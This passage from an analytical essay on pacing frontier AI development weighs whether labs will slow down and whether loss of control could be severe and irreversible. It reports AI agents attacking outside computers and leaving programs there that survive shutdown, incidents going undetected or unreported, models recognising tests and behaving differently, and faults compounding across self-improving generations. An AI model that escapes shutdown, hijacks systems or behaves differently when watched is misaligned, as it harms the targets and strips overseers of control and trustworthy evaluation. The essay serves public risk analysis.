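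Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* replies that slowing down American companies would also slow down Chinese companies, which would have less capable American models to draw on. If so, the US would lose less of its lead by slowing down alone than Amodei's objection assumes, but only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American models.

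Musk doubts that research will slow, but thinks companies could compromise by withholding new capabilities from the public. This would limit misuse by customers but do little to slow self-improvement, because a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Governments are not currently requiring companies to slow down. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, and Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* as calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's development. Stanton (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The evidence supports a weaker version of the fourth premise, in which companies will slow down by weeks on their own but longer delays probably require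 a law or an agreement that also binds their rivals.

### Severe and irreversible harm

The incidents so far support the fifth premise only weakly. Nobody was hurt in the OpenAI incident, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He knows the technology well, but he is describing a possibility rather than making a measured forecast.

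How far people can limit the damage depends largely on where the agent runs and how soon they notice a problem. The staff can shut the agent down while its weights, notes and tools are on the company's own machines. They cannot shut down programs that it has placed on other people's computers, and restoring an earlier version of the agent does not remove those programs.

Detection has been slow. One of the targets noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and no agent alerted a researcher. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two more incidents, from May and June 2026, that came to light later. OpenAI did not report the one in May, so the public record is probably incomplete. Testing before release may also miss such behaviour, because advanced models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, as National Law Review notes.

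Self-improvement could increase the harm from detecting faults late. One AI company has warned that misalignment could compound as each generation of models helps to build the next. Suppose a fault affects 1 percent of a model's decisions, and each new generation has r times the fault rate of the one before. After ten generations, the rate falls to about 0.1 percent if r is 0.8, but rises to about 58 percent if r is 1.5. Good testing lowers r, and so might AI that does safety research, which is one reason OpenAI gives for building an automated researcher. But according to Mint, OpenAI said publicly in September that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

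Nobody yet knows whether r is above or below 1 for leading models. When Claude Sonnet 5 trained a slightly more capable model, that model scored somewhat lower on a safety audit than the released version, but the experiment covered only one generation. Temporary loss of control over particular agents has already happened, and functional autonomy over learning makes it harder to predict which agents will be next. Permanent loss would require a dangerous fault that persists or grows from one version to the next and goes undetected, in an agent that its developer can no longer shut down.

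Evaluators inside the companies could look for such faults across several generations, but the public may not be able to check their findings. In the November assessment, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that the details could help other developers go faster.
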